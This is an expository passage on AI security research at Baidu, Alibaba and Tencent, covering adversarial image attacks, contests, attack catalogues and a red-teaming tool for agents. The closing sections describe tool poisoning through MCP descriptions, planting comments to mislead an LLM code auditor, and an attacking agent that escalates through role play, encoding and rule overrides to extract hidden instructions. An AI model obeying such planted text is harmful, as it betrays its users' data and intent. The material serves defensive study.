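| Service | Unaltered cats recognized | Escaped after a simple change | Escaped after image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

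Amazon did much better than the others against simple changes. Goodman and Wei suspected that it cleaned up pictures before classifying them.

Microsoft's results are hard to interpret because its service failed to label 42 of the 100 unaltered cats correctly, as the first column shows. If the researchers counted every picture not labeled "cat" as an escape, as their description suggests, the service would have had an "escape rate" of 42% without any attack. A vague but correct answer such as "mammal" would also count as an escape under that rule.

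Image fusion's success rate of nearly 100% is less impressive than it looks. The attack reached that rate when α was between 0.1 and 0.2, so 80% to 90% of the picture came from the background. Goodman and Wei point out that a person can still recognize the cat at α = 0.2. That may be enough for someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter, but a service that describes the background instead of the cat hasn't clearly made a mistake.

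The results with noise are more convincing, though they differ from earlier ones. The lab changed 1% to 4% of the pixels to black or white and fooled every service except Amazon's almost every time. An earlier study that the researchers cite had to change 14.25% of the pixels on average to fool Google's service. The lab's images were only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have made them easier to corrupt with noise.

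The lab couldn't retrain the cloud services, so it tested defences on its own network, which distinguished cats from three kinds of fish. Training the network on rotated and grey pictures and using noise filters raised accuracy from 50% to 95% on pictures with black and white dots, and from 40% to 80% on pictures with altered colours. Against image fusion, accuracy started at 25%, no better than random guessing among the four kinds of animal, and rose only to 40%.

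### One picture against several filters

People who post forbidden pictures often have to get past more than one check. An advertisement for a pornographic site, for example, may contain a naked body and a web address, and a platform can search for either. An attack designed to confuse a classifier may leave the address readable.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, looked for one kind of change that would defeat all such checks. They compared it to lowering a photograph's contrast until nobody can make out what it shows, except that they lowered the contrast inside the network. Their program alters the picture to reduce the standard deviation of the numbers that one of the network's middle layers produces. If all those numbers were equal, later layers would have no information to use.

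The attack doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer for a picture, so the attacker needs neither labels nor a model built for the same task. The researchers used VGG-16, a public classifier, to alter the pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. They sent the altered pictures to four Google services without having queried those services to prepare the attack. They tested 100 pictures for each task and treated Google's answers on the unaltered pictures as correct, so every service started with a score of 100.

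| Google service | Score after the better of two older attacks | Score after X-Lab's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pictures | 39 | 23 |
| Finding objects | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Flagging pornography | 57 | 35 |
| Reading words | 15.9 | 4.1 |

The gain is large for image labeling and pornography detection but small for object detection. The paper compares the attack with other attacks but not with random noise of the same strength. That comparison would have been useful, especially for small printed words, which random noise may also make hard to read.

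This is perhaps X-Lab's most practical result, because the attacker has a clear motive and can try another picture if the first one fails, which is much harder to do when attacking a car.

### AdvBox and Perceptron

X-Lab collected many of its methods in AdvBox, a free toolbox first released in 2018. Without such a tool, a researcher has to write separate code for each framework to obtain the model's predictions and gradients, search for a change to the input that fools the model, and check each result. AdvBox provides a common interface to several frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Baidu's own PaddlePaddle, so the user only has to choose a model and an attack. Some of the attacks also adjust their settings automatically to find the smallest change that works.

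*Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) lists six standard attacks and six defences, all published by others. The lab's own additions were mainly support for cloud services and some ready-made scenarios. In one scenario, a T-shirt pattern hides its wearer from an object detector. The lab showed it at the DEF CON China hacking conference and also published the software for the camera. Goodman and colleagues write that their pattern is smaller than earlier ones and less affected by folds and turns, but they give no success rate. Their published pictures use a sheet of paper instead of the shirt.

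Perceptron, a separate part of the project, searches for the smallest disturbance to a picture that makes a model fail. The user chooses the model, the picture, the kind of disturbance and what counts as failure. According to its documentation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, it works with cloud services as well as local models. Its *perceptron.benchmarks* page lists calculated attacks alongside ordinary disturbances such as blur, rotation, noise and changes in brightness.

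The score is normally the mean squared error between the original and the altered picture. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a model first fails when 1% of the pixels have changed by 0.5 each. Its score is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. If another model first fails when the same kind of noise has changed 4% of the pixels, its score is 0.01, so it is four times as robust by this measure.

A model can look more robust than it is if the search misses a change that would fool it, as with the lane detectors that Sato and Chen tested. For some disturbances, Perceptron avoids this problem by proving a bound instead of searching. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* charts the rotation angles within which a model's answer provably stays the same. Rotation also needs its own scale because turning a picture by a few degrees changes many pixels, so the squared error is large even though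 a person hardly notices the difference.

X-Lab seems to have stopped maintaining both programs. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists Perceptron's last change as August 2022 and shows no change to AdvBox for more than three years. The programs still show what the lab thought developers should test, including bad weather and blur as well as deliberate attacks.

### What happened on production cars

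X-Lab's cloud experiments tested commercial products from the start. Those services may have improved since, but they are still not immune to attack. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes a transfer attack on Baidu's cloud service, which recognizes over 100,000 kinds of object. The researchers altered 60 pictures using Inception-v3, an older public network, and sent them to Baidu. Their method's success rate was at least 5% higher than those of earlier attacks, both at changing the top label and at removing the right answer from the top five.

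X-Lab never tested its driving attacks on a production car, and the evidence from similar attacks is much less favourable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, but success on one car is weak evidence that the attack would work on others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on traffic sign recognition in four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They say only that the cars were four of these five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at NDSS 2025, a security conference. Qi Alfred Chen, a co-author, had also worked on X-Lab's tracking attack.

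The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They generated each attack using each of two public detectors, then tested it with whichever signs a car could recognize, stop or 25 mph speed limit. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph, in sunny weather on an empty rooftop car park.

| Attack | Success when transferred between research models | Successful runs on production cars |
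|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. Laboratory results did not predict which attack was best. FTE, which transferred most easily between research models, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had demonstrated it on another, unnamed car model.

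Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 71%. But the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs overall, which leaves little doubt that they rarely transferred to these cars. The slow speed and good light should have helped the attacker, which makes the result more striking.

Wang and colleagues found part of a possible explanation in how the cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, because they kept its position stored until they had passed it. X-Lab's tracker kept a missing object for only two seconds.

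If a car has such a memory, an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognize it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 80% chance of working at each. The chance of hiding the sign at all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but a researcher who averaged the results over all the frames would still report a success rate of 80%. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model.

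Memory can't explain all the failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two of them worked on had a memory. The simplest explanation for most of the failures is that the patterns, which were made on public detectors, didn't fool the cars' own detectors. The attacks in *Perception Deception* would face the same obstacle, because their patches also depend on knowing the model. An attacker with Keen Lab's kind of access to the car would not have this problem.

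The same memory makes it easier to trick a car into detecting a stop sign that isn't there, though the researchers did not try this on the four cars. An attack with a 20% chance of success at each of ten moments would succeed at least once in about 89% of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The car would then remember the sign until it had driven past the spot.

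## Alibaba's attack research and public contests

At Alibaba, the hackers and the people who attacked AI were mostly different people. The company had security researchers who broke into hardware, and in 2017 some of them listed AI among their interests. But the known attacks on AI models came from colleagues who published at machine learning conferences. Those colleagues also had outsiders do much of the attacking, through public contests that Alibaba ran with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

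### Turning a gyroscope with sound

At Black Hat USA in July 2017, three researchers from Alibaba Security and two colleagues from Tsinghua and CAICT, a government research institute, used sound to disturb the motion sensors in consumer devices. The same Alibaba team had spoken at Black Hat Europe in 2015 about faking time and position signals. *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains how the sound attack worked.

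Phones, drones and virtual reality headsets track their movement with tiny mechanical sensors built into chips. An accelerometer, for example, contains a small mass on springs. When the device speeds up, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass swing even if the device is still.

A gyroscope, which measures rotation, keeps its mass vibrating at a fixed frequency ω₀. When the device turns, the mass also begins to swing sideways at this frequency, with an amplitude *A* that depends on how fast the device is turning. To find *A*, the chip multiplies the sideways movement by 2 cos ω₀*t* and filters out the fast part of the result:

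2*A* cos² ω₀*t* = *A* + *A* cos 2ω₀*t* → *A*

Ultrasound can push the mass sideways too. If it has frequency ωᵤ and phase φ and moves the mass with amplitude *A*ᵤ, the same calculation gives

*A*ᵤ cos[(ω₀ − ωᵤ)*t* − φ]

The chip reports this as rotation. Suppose the mass vibrates at 27,000 Hz and the attacker plays a tone of 27,000.25 Hz. The device then appears to turn one way for two seconds and the other way for the next two. If the attacker shifts the tone's phase by half a cycle every two seconds, the device appears to keep turning in the same direction.

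Other researchers had already used sound to jam gyroscopes and control accelerometers. Wang and colleagues used it to control a gyroscope's output as well. They tried the attack on headsets from Oculus, HTC and Microsoft, an iPhone 7, a Samsung Galaxy S7, a DJI drone, two small balancing robots and a self-balancing scooter. On their project page, they write that they could change the direction a user faced in a virtual world, make that world shake, and make the scooter lose its balance. They also changed how the drone flew, which they thought could lead to a crash.

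The listed parts cost only $28.40 with the cheaper of two signal generators. But the slides give no success rates or distances. They list long-range attacks as future work, and a slide about real cars contains only a question mark.

Like an adversarial example, the attack gives a false measurement to software that is working as intended. But it needs no machine learning, and none of the devices had to recognize anything for it to work.

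### Captchas that confuse machines

Alibaba's Turing Lab used adversarial examples as a defence, in captchas. These are small tests, such as reading distorted letters, that websites use to keep out automated programs. A marketplace needs them because fraudsters use programs to open accounts in bulk and place fake orders. Neural networks have become good at reading distorted letters, and distorting the letters further mostly annoys customers. An adversarial captcha contains a pattern that confuses a neural network but hardly bothers a person.

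The website normally doesn't know which network the fraudsters use, so it has to rely on a transfer attack from a captcha reader it has trained itself. But the attack doesn't have to succeed every time. A program that reads each letter correctly 95% of the time solves a four-letter captcha in 0.95⁴ = 81% of cases. If the pattern lowers the program's accuracy to 60% per letter, it solves only 0.6⁴ = 13%. The program then needs about eight attempts for each success, and the failures make it easier to spot.

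Fraudsters can adapt, though, by filtering the pattern out, or by paying people to read a few thousand of the new captchas and then retraining their network on them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such defences, therefore warns that a defence that works against a fixed solver may fail against one designed with knowledge of the defence. It also calls for tests against newer models that handle both pictures and text, and against agents that operate a computer through its screen. A pattern designed to confuse a small letter-reading network may well have little effect on these.

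### Measuring defences in a contest

Alibaba ran a series of contests, the AI Security Challengers Program, on its own competition platform, TianChi. Two of the 2021 contests accompanied the *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, Su (2021) named Tsinghua, the University of Illinois and Alibaba Security as organizers and gave the total prize money as $100K.

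A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. This problem had already affected tests of lane detectors, and the first contest addressed it. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, point out that stronger attacks had soon defeated most published defences. They asked contestants for a better general white-box attack, which would measure defences more accurately.

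The contestants had to attack image classifiers, all trained on adversarial examples. In each stage, 13 of the 15 models classified tiny pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and the other two classified photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. An attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Its score was the percentage of pictures that a model misclassified, averaged over all the models.

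Contestants submitted their attack program rather than finished pictures. The program could calculate an average of at most 100 gradients and 200 predictions per picture, and had to finish the whole run within three hours on one graphics processor. The best 100 teams from the first stage went on to a second, with 15 different models that the organizers kept secret, which stopped teams from tuning their attacks to particular models. The best 20 then competed in a final on the same secret models, with 10,000 pictures from each collection.

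More than 1,600 teams submitted over 2,500 entries, about 100 of which the organizers considered high-quality attacks. The winning team, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, scored 51.104, and the sixth-place team scored 50.887. Second and third place were 0.006 points apart, a difference of 9 out of 150,000 attacks on individual pictures.

The results were so close partly because few pictures separated the teams. The third-placed team, S3L, found that about half the pictures were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible. The remaining 10% took many steps to attack. S3L therefore first attacked each picture with a larger change than the rules allowed, for example twice the limit. If even that failed, the program skipped the picture and used its remaining calculations on others.

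The winning team also skipped difficult pictures and made repeated attempts on the rest, 17 in all, with later attempts running for longer. Within each attempt, it began with large steps and gradually reduced them:

η = ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π*i*/*T*)) + η_min

Here η is the size of step *i*, and *T* is the number of steps in the attempt. The largest step was 8 brightness levels and the smallest almost zero, so the steps were about 4 levels halfway through. The attack uses large steps to search widely and small ones to avoid jumping over a good solution.

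The fourth-placed team, BorderLine, reported how its score in the first stage rose as it added one idea after another.

| BorderLine's attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary small steps along the gradient | 46.18 |
| With more varied starting points (ODI) | 51.76 |
| Also aiming at a particular wrong answer in each attempt | 52.09 |
| Also carrying some momentum from one step to the next | 52.23 |
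| With BorderLine's own starting points instead of ODI | 52.40 |

ODI starts each attempt by pushing the model's output in a random direction, which spreads the attempts out better than random pixel noise does. Other researchers had published it in 2020. It accounted for about 90% of BorderLine's improvement, and the team's own invention added 0.17 points. The contest was a good test of how to combine known methods within a fixed budget, but it did not make attacks much stronger.

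A score of 51 also includes pictures that the models would have got wrong anyway, so the attacks fooled the models on fewer than 51% of the pictures. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that one defended model with the same design as a contest model classified 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and about 63% after an attack. The paper's attack, a more developed form of the winning team's method, needed about a sixth as many gradient calculations as AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to get much the same result against this model. Developers are more likely to test a defence properly if the test takes less computation.

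### Changes that people can see

The second contest dropped the limit on how much a pixel could change. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that real attackers don't have to make their changes invisible, as long as people can still recognize what the picture shows.

Without a limit, however, the organizers needed another way to exclude cheating, such as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog so that the model would no longer label it "cat". Baidu's X-Lab had faced a similar difficulty with its blended cat pictures. Alibaba and Tsinghua screened for such cheating with two measures of picture quality and then a panel of people.

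The organizers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. In the first two, a program calculated the score:

*S* = 100 × *S*_ASR × *S*_FID × *S*_LPIPS

*S*_ASR is the share of pictures that fooled the model. *S*_FID falls when the altered pictures as a group look less like natural photographs, and *S*_LPIPS falls when each altered picture looks less like its original. All three lie between 0 and 1. An attack that fooled the model 80% of the time and got 0.9 on each quality measure would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8. Because the formula multiplies the three, a high success rate couldn't make up for ruined pictures.

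Contestants had no access to the target models' internals, so they had to build their attacks on other networks. For the second stage, which lasted only seven days, the organizers switched to larger models. In both stages, they blurred and padded the pictures before classification to weaken the attacks.

Ten teams reached the final on their scores and ten more because experts recommended them. Five people compared each altered picture with the original, voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its quality on five levels. A picture earned nothing if the model still classified it correctly or if the majority thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise it earned up to one point, so a perfect entry would have scored 5,000.

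| Team | Fooled the models, first stage | Fooled the models, second stage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87% | 83% | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46% | 76% | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 93% | 77% | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95% | 80% | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78% | 80% | 1,805 |

AdvRandom, with members from Peking University and the University of Waterloo, won by making each change no larger than necessary. The team divided its networks into two groups of eight. It used the first group to calculate an attack that changed pixels by at most 4 brightness levels, then tested the altered picture on the second. If the second group still gave the right answer a probability of 1% or more, the team raised the limit to 6 levels, then 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 as needed. The second group stood in for the unknown target, so the test gave the team some idea of whether the picture would fool it.

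To hide its changes, GoodAdv used a Fourier transform to split each picture into coarse and fine patterns, and changed the fine ones more because human eyes are less sensitive to them. It also applied the same changes to red, green and blue, because shifts in colour are easy to notice.

In the final, Advers fooled the model with 95% of its pictures, but human judges gave the successful ones an average of only 1.9 out of 5 for quality. AdvRandom won with a success rate of roughly 78% because its successful pictures averaged 2.85. Even the winner got less than half of the possible points, so these attacks were still far from producing pictures that looked untouched.

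The number of competing teams is uncertain. Chen and colleagues counted 3,007 entries from around one hundred teams, while AdvRandom's members later wrote in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) that they finished first out of 1,559 teams. The figure of 1,559 probably includes teams that registered but never submitted anything. The ten best teams won prizes.

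Few of the leading contestants were hackers like those at Keen Lab. The top six teams in the first contest and the top five in the second came from universities and research institutes, including one team from the People's Liberation Army's Army Engineering University. The contests supplied the models and rewarded skill in optimization, rather than the skill in finding and exploiting product flaws that Pwn2Own rewarded. The contests could also help Alibaba find recruits.

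### An attack without any knowledge of the target

Qilong Zhang, a member of the winning white-box team, was also an intern at Alibaba, where he worked on a harder form of transfer attack. Earlier attacks usually assumed that the attacker could get a model trained on the same kind of pictures as the target. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) assumed that the attacker has only ImageNet and the public networks trained on it, knows nothing about the target's training data, and can't query the target.

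An attack developed on everyday photographs can fool a model that tells aircraft types apart. As with X-Lab's attacks on cloud services, this is largely because networks built for different tasks rely on similar features. Although ImageNet's categories are of no use to an aircraft classifier, the edges and textures that a network's first layers detect are useful for both tasks, so an attack that destroys this information can mislead both models.

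The researchers therefore aimed at a middle layer instead of the final answer. They trained a second network, a generator, that takes a picture *x* and produces an altered version *x*′. Its training minimized

cos(*F*(*x*′), *F*(*x*))

where *F* is the output of a middle layer in a public network. The cosine measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are unrelated. If a layer responds to the original with (3, 1, 0) and to the altered picture with (0, 1, 3), the cosine is 1/10, so little of the original response remains. The program also kept every pixel within 10 brightness levels of the original.

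The generator was trained once on each of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It could then alter any picture in a single pass, without calculating a gradient. Most of the earlier attacks in the comparison needed 100 steps for each picture.

Two additions made the attack less dependent on ImageNet. The first, random normalization, changed the brightness and contrast of the training pictures at random:

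*x* → σ(*x* − μ′)/σ′ + μ

Here μ and σ are the usual average and spread of ImageNet's pixel values, and μ′ and σ′ are random. With the paper's settings, the contrast typically fell to about 30% of the original. This was useful preparation for target datasets whose pixel values vary much less than ImageNet's, such as a set of house-number images with about half the spread.

The second addition concentrated the attack on the object. A layer of the network produces many maps of the picture, each responding to a different feature, and some respond mainly to the background. Zhang and colleagues averaged all the maps, which outlined the object surprisingly well even when the network had never learned to recognize that kind of object. They then gave the outlined areas more weight.

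The table shows results for a generator trained against the public network DenseNet-169 with random normalization. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three target models. The third column gives results for the most damaging earlier attack the researchers tried.

| Pictures | Accuracy without attack | After the best earlier attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 86.9% | 50.5% | 29.9% |
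| Car models | 93.6% | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Aircraft types | 92.1% | 38.9% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 categories) | 74.3% | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 categories) | 93.8% | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| STL-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 77.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 88.7% | 81.5% |

The attack works very well on models that classify birds, cars and aircraft, but the model that reads house numbers still gets more than 80% of pictures right. The explanation about shared features predicts this difference, because a network that only has to recognize digits doesn't need most of the textures that help identify a bird.

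Another, simpler explanation may be that the developers of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers started from public networks trained on ImageNet, as X-Lab assumed many companies do. The classifiers' early layers would then closely resemble the ones the generator had learned to disrupt. This would make the result less surprising, though still just as useful to an attacker.

The attacker's choice of public network also made a large difference. Averaged over birds, cars and aircraft, accuracy fell to 27.7% with the generator trained against DenseNet-169, but only to 47.8% with the one trained against VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 worked best, lowering accuracy to 52.8%. An attacker who can't query the target can't tell which generator will work best, so the best figures overstate what such an attacker could expect.

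The earlier attacks in the comparison included dispersion reduction, X-Lab's method against Google's services. It calculates a new change for each picture. With DenseNet-169, it lowered average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft only from 90.9% to 80.8%. The test limited changes to 10 brightness levels, whereas X-Lab had allowed 16, so the method may do better under the original conditions.

Zhang and colleagues warned owners that a deployed model isn't safe even if they reveal nothing about it, but the researchers tested only research models. X-Lab's experiments on cloud services make the warning plausible for uploaded pictures. It may not apply to cameras on the road, because the sticker attacks on production cars failed.

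### EasyRobust and the researchers' backgrounds

The same group also built tools for defenders. EasyRobust, a free library for training and testing image models, covers two kinds of robustness: resistance to adversarial examples, and accuracy on pictures that have ordinary damage or differ from the training data (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *EasyRobust*). Baidu's Perceptron tested for similar problems, but EasyRobust also helps developers train models to handle them. Alibaba-AAIG, the code page of the company's Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory, lists EasyRobust and the program for *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

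Six Alibaba researchers co-wrote that paper or the reports on the two contests, and none of them had worked on the sound attack. Several had already published at CVPR and AAAI, an AI conference, on topics such as automatically combining attacks, misleading image search and fooling a classifier with a laser beam. These publications suggest a background in machine learning, but they don't show a full career history, and some of the researchers may have done other security work before.

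Their topics were still close to Alibaba's problems with fraud. Shoppers use image search to find products, fraudsters use programs to solve captchas, and sellers of banned goods have a reason to disguise their photographs. Alibaba also employed conventional bug hunters, one of whom reported the serious Log4j flaw in 2021. But the best evidence of a hacker there turning towards AI is the sound team's stated interest in it.

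## Tencent Zhuque Lab and attacks on AI agents

The image classifiers in Alibaba's contests only labeled images, while an AI agent also takes actions. Its next action depends on what its tools return, so anyone who can influence what it reads may be able to make it act. Tencent's Zhuque Lab has published a program for testing such agents and has found flaws in the software that runs them.

Tencent set up Zhuque Lab in 2019 as part of its Security Platform Department. The lab's *About Us* page lists its subjects as the security of language models and agents, the use of AI in security work, and the detection of AI-generated content. In 2020 the lab described its field more broadly, including practical attacks in general as well as AI security. The department's head is Yong Yang, probably the same Yang Yong who led Blade when it announced a flaw in TensorFlow in 2017.

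### A matrix of attacks on AI

Security staff often plan their defences with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts the techniques by stage of intrusion. Zhuque Lab and Tencent AI Lab made a similar catalogue of attacks on AI, *AISecMatrix*, which covers a model's life from the first software installation to everyday use.

| Stage | Some of the attacks listed |
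|---|---|
| Setting up hardware and software | Exploiting bugs in frameworks, altering chips, publishing malicious models |
| Collecting data | Adding training pictures that teach the model a hidden mistake |
| Training | Recovering private data from gradients, tampering with the training code |
| Deployment | Changing the numbers in the model file |
| Use | Adversarial examples, copying a model by querying it |

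Changing a model file, one of the attacks listed in *AISecMatrix*, requires both a hacker's skills and a mathematician's. *AISecMatrix* cites an experiment in which researchers flipped 13 of a classifier's 93 million bits, reducing its accuracy on ImageNet from 70% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

Flipping a few bits can do this much damage because some bits change a weight far more than others. Suppose the model stores each weight as a signed eight-bit whole number. The weight 3 is 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 00000010, or 2, which hardly matters. Flipping the first gives 10000011, which the computer reads as −125. The weight now dominates the others in its sum, and the error spreads to later layers.

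The attacker first needs write access to the file or the computer's memory, which takes ordinary hacking, and then has to find the few bits that matter, which is an optimization problem. *AISecMatrix* notes that academics seldom discussed this kind of tampering, although it works directly in practice. A digital signature would reveal a change to the file, but not a change the attacker makes in memory after the program has loaded the file.

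Tencent Tech's *What's Inside Tencent's AI Security Attack Matrix?* reports that the team collected thousands of papers and real incidents and spent six months refining the matrix. The team also graded the attacks as well established, still under research or only a potential threat, which is useful to a company that can't defend against everything at once.

Zhuque Lab calls the matrix the world's first systematic framework of this kind. It mentions an incident from June 2020, so Tencent can't have finished it before then. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a very similar matrix that October, made with MITRE and 11 other organizations or contributors, including IBM and Nvidia. Tencent was therefore first by less than five months, if at all. The American matrix has lasted better, since its successor, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020),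 was still being updated in May 2026.

Tencent's matrix has no entry for agents. In its scenarios, attackers mislead, damage or steal a model, but they can also try to give an agent instructions.

### Four layers, four methods

Zhuque Lab's main work on agents is AI-Infra-Guard, a free program for red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) describes an early version with three functions and acknowledges help from Keen Lab and others. In March 2026 the lab added a way to test running agents. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain the design and argue that no single method can test a whole agent, because its four layers fail in different ways.

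| Layer | Example of a failure | How the program tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Anyone on the internet can use a company's model server | Compares the server's replies with fixed rules |
| Tools and protocols | A tool lets outsiders run commands | Has a language model read the tool's code |
| Behaviour | A customer service agent reveals another customer's orders | Holds a conversation with the agent |
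| Model | The model answers a dangerous request if it is in code | Tries thousands of requests and counts the failures |

The proposed rule is to use the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing enough evidence for the layer. This is convincing at the two ends of the table, because comparing version numbers doesn't require a language model, and how often a model will refuse can't be determined by a fixed rule.

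It is less convincing for behaviour. Yang and colleagues hold that a conversation can establish a flaw in an agent's behaviour, and they reserve statistics for the model. One conversation can prove that an agent leaks data, but a few failed attempts don't prove that it is safe, because agents don't always give the same reply. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times will miss the flaw 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

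### Matching versions with known flaws

For the infrastructure layer, the program sends web requests to a server and looks for 107 "fingerprints" in the replies. A page titled "Dify", for example, identifies Dify, a platform for building agents. The program then finds the software's version and checks it against 1,443 rules about known vulnerabilities in 75 software components. The method is classic vulnerability scanning, to which the lab added a way to compare the irregular version numbers that AI projects use and the collection of rules, since older scanners had few entries for AI software.

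The program converts these version numbers to a common form. Build "b7824" of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, becomes 7824, and "latest" becomes the highest possible version. These conversions can hide flaws. The program turns "1.0.0rc1", a trial version that comes before 1.0.0, into 1.0.0. If developers fixed a flaw in the final 1.0.0, a rule for all versions below 1.0.0 would miss it in the trial version. No rule of this kind would flag a server that reports its version as "latest", even if nobody had updated it for a year.

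The program is also likely to raise false alarms, because when it recognizes a component but can't find its version, it still reports the component's known flaws. According to Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's page, the developers added 281 entries in March 2026 for OpenClaw alone, an open-source agent that had become very popular earlier that year. A fully patched copy that hides its version could trigger hundreds of warnings. The claim of "near-zero false positives" better fits another group of rules, which request a file that should be private, such as an agent's configuration, and report a flaw only if the server returns it.

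AI-Infra-Guard has no login, which is a weakness that an infrastructure scan is meant to find. Tencent warns users not to run the tool on a public network.

### Auditing tools and skills

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the American AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use, so an attacker can put instructions in them, a technique called "tool poisoning". For example, the description of a tool for looking up share prices might include an instruction to read the user's private files. The tool's code may be harmless, so a conventional code scanner would find nothing wrong.

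AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to audit a project in three stages. The model first reads the project to understand what it does, then searches the code for flaws, and finally rechecks the suspected flaws to remove false alarms. It can open and search files and decides what to read next, up to a fixed number of steps.

Its ten rules are written descriptions. Each covers one kind of flaw, the code that suggests it, and when the model should not report it. These exceptions take up a substantial part of the text because language models that audit code tend to report too much. The model is also supposed to ignore flaws that an attacker can't reach over a network.

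If the code isn't available, the program connects to the running server and calls its tools with test inputs. It looks for evidence of a security problem only in the server's replies, such as one containing a database it tried to steal, because the program wrote the requests itself.

The auditor is itself open to attack because it reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker could use a comment in the code to tell it to ignore a flaw. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to treat everything it reads as data. The surrounding software also prevents that text from adding tasks or ending the audit, and the model can't open files outside the project. These limits restrict what a deceived auditor can do, but an attacker could still get a backdoor past it by passing the backdoor off as a harmless test function. Yang and colleagues report no test of this defence.

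The same method works for skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, much as extensions do to a browser. A skill contains written instructions for the model and often scripts. The scanner first searches for warning signs, such as a script that downloads and runs another program. The language model then compares what the skill does with what it is supposed to do. Reading a file of passwords may be normal for a skill that manages settings, but not for one that makes animated pictures. The scanner labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious without ever running it.

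Tencent Zhuque Lab says it used these tools to scan thousands of MCP projects in 2025 and found more than 4,000 problems, including ordinary programming errors and new kinds of AI risk. In April 2026 it reported on another scan, of more than 50,000 skills from ClawHub, where OpenClaw users get them.

### Attacking a running agent by conversation

Outsiders usually can't see the code of a company's finished agent, but they can talk to it. AI-Infra-Guard therefore uses an attacking agent that can only send messages and read the replies. The attacking agent first finds out what the target can do, so it doesn't waste messages on tools the target doesn't have. It then tries up to four kinds of attack.

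| Attack | What counts as success | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The reply contains a real password, personal data or the agent's hidden instructions | Strong |
| Tool abuse | The reply contains the output of a forbidden command, or a code word from a page the tester controls | Strong |
| Indirect injection | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document | Fairly strong |
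| Authorization bypass | The agent shows another user's data or acts as an administrator | Weaker, because it depends on who is allowed to do what |

The attacker begins with direct questions that look harmless. If the target refuses, the attacker tries role play or encoded requests, and only then openly tries to override the target's rules. It stops looking for a particular kind of flaw once it has confirmed one example. This saves money, since the owner pays for every message, but the developer learns only one way to extract a secret, not how many others there are.

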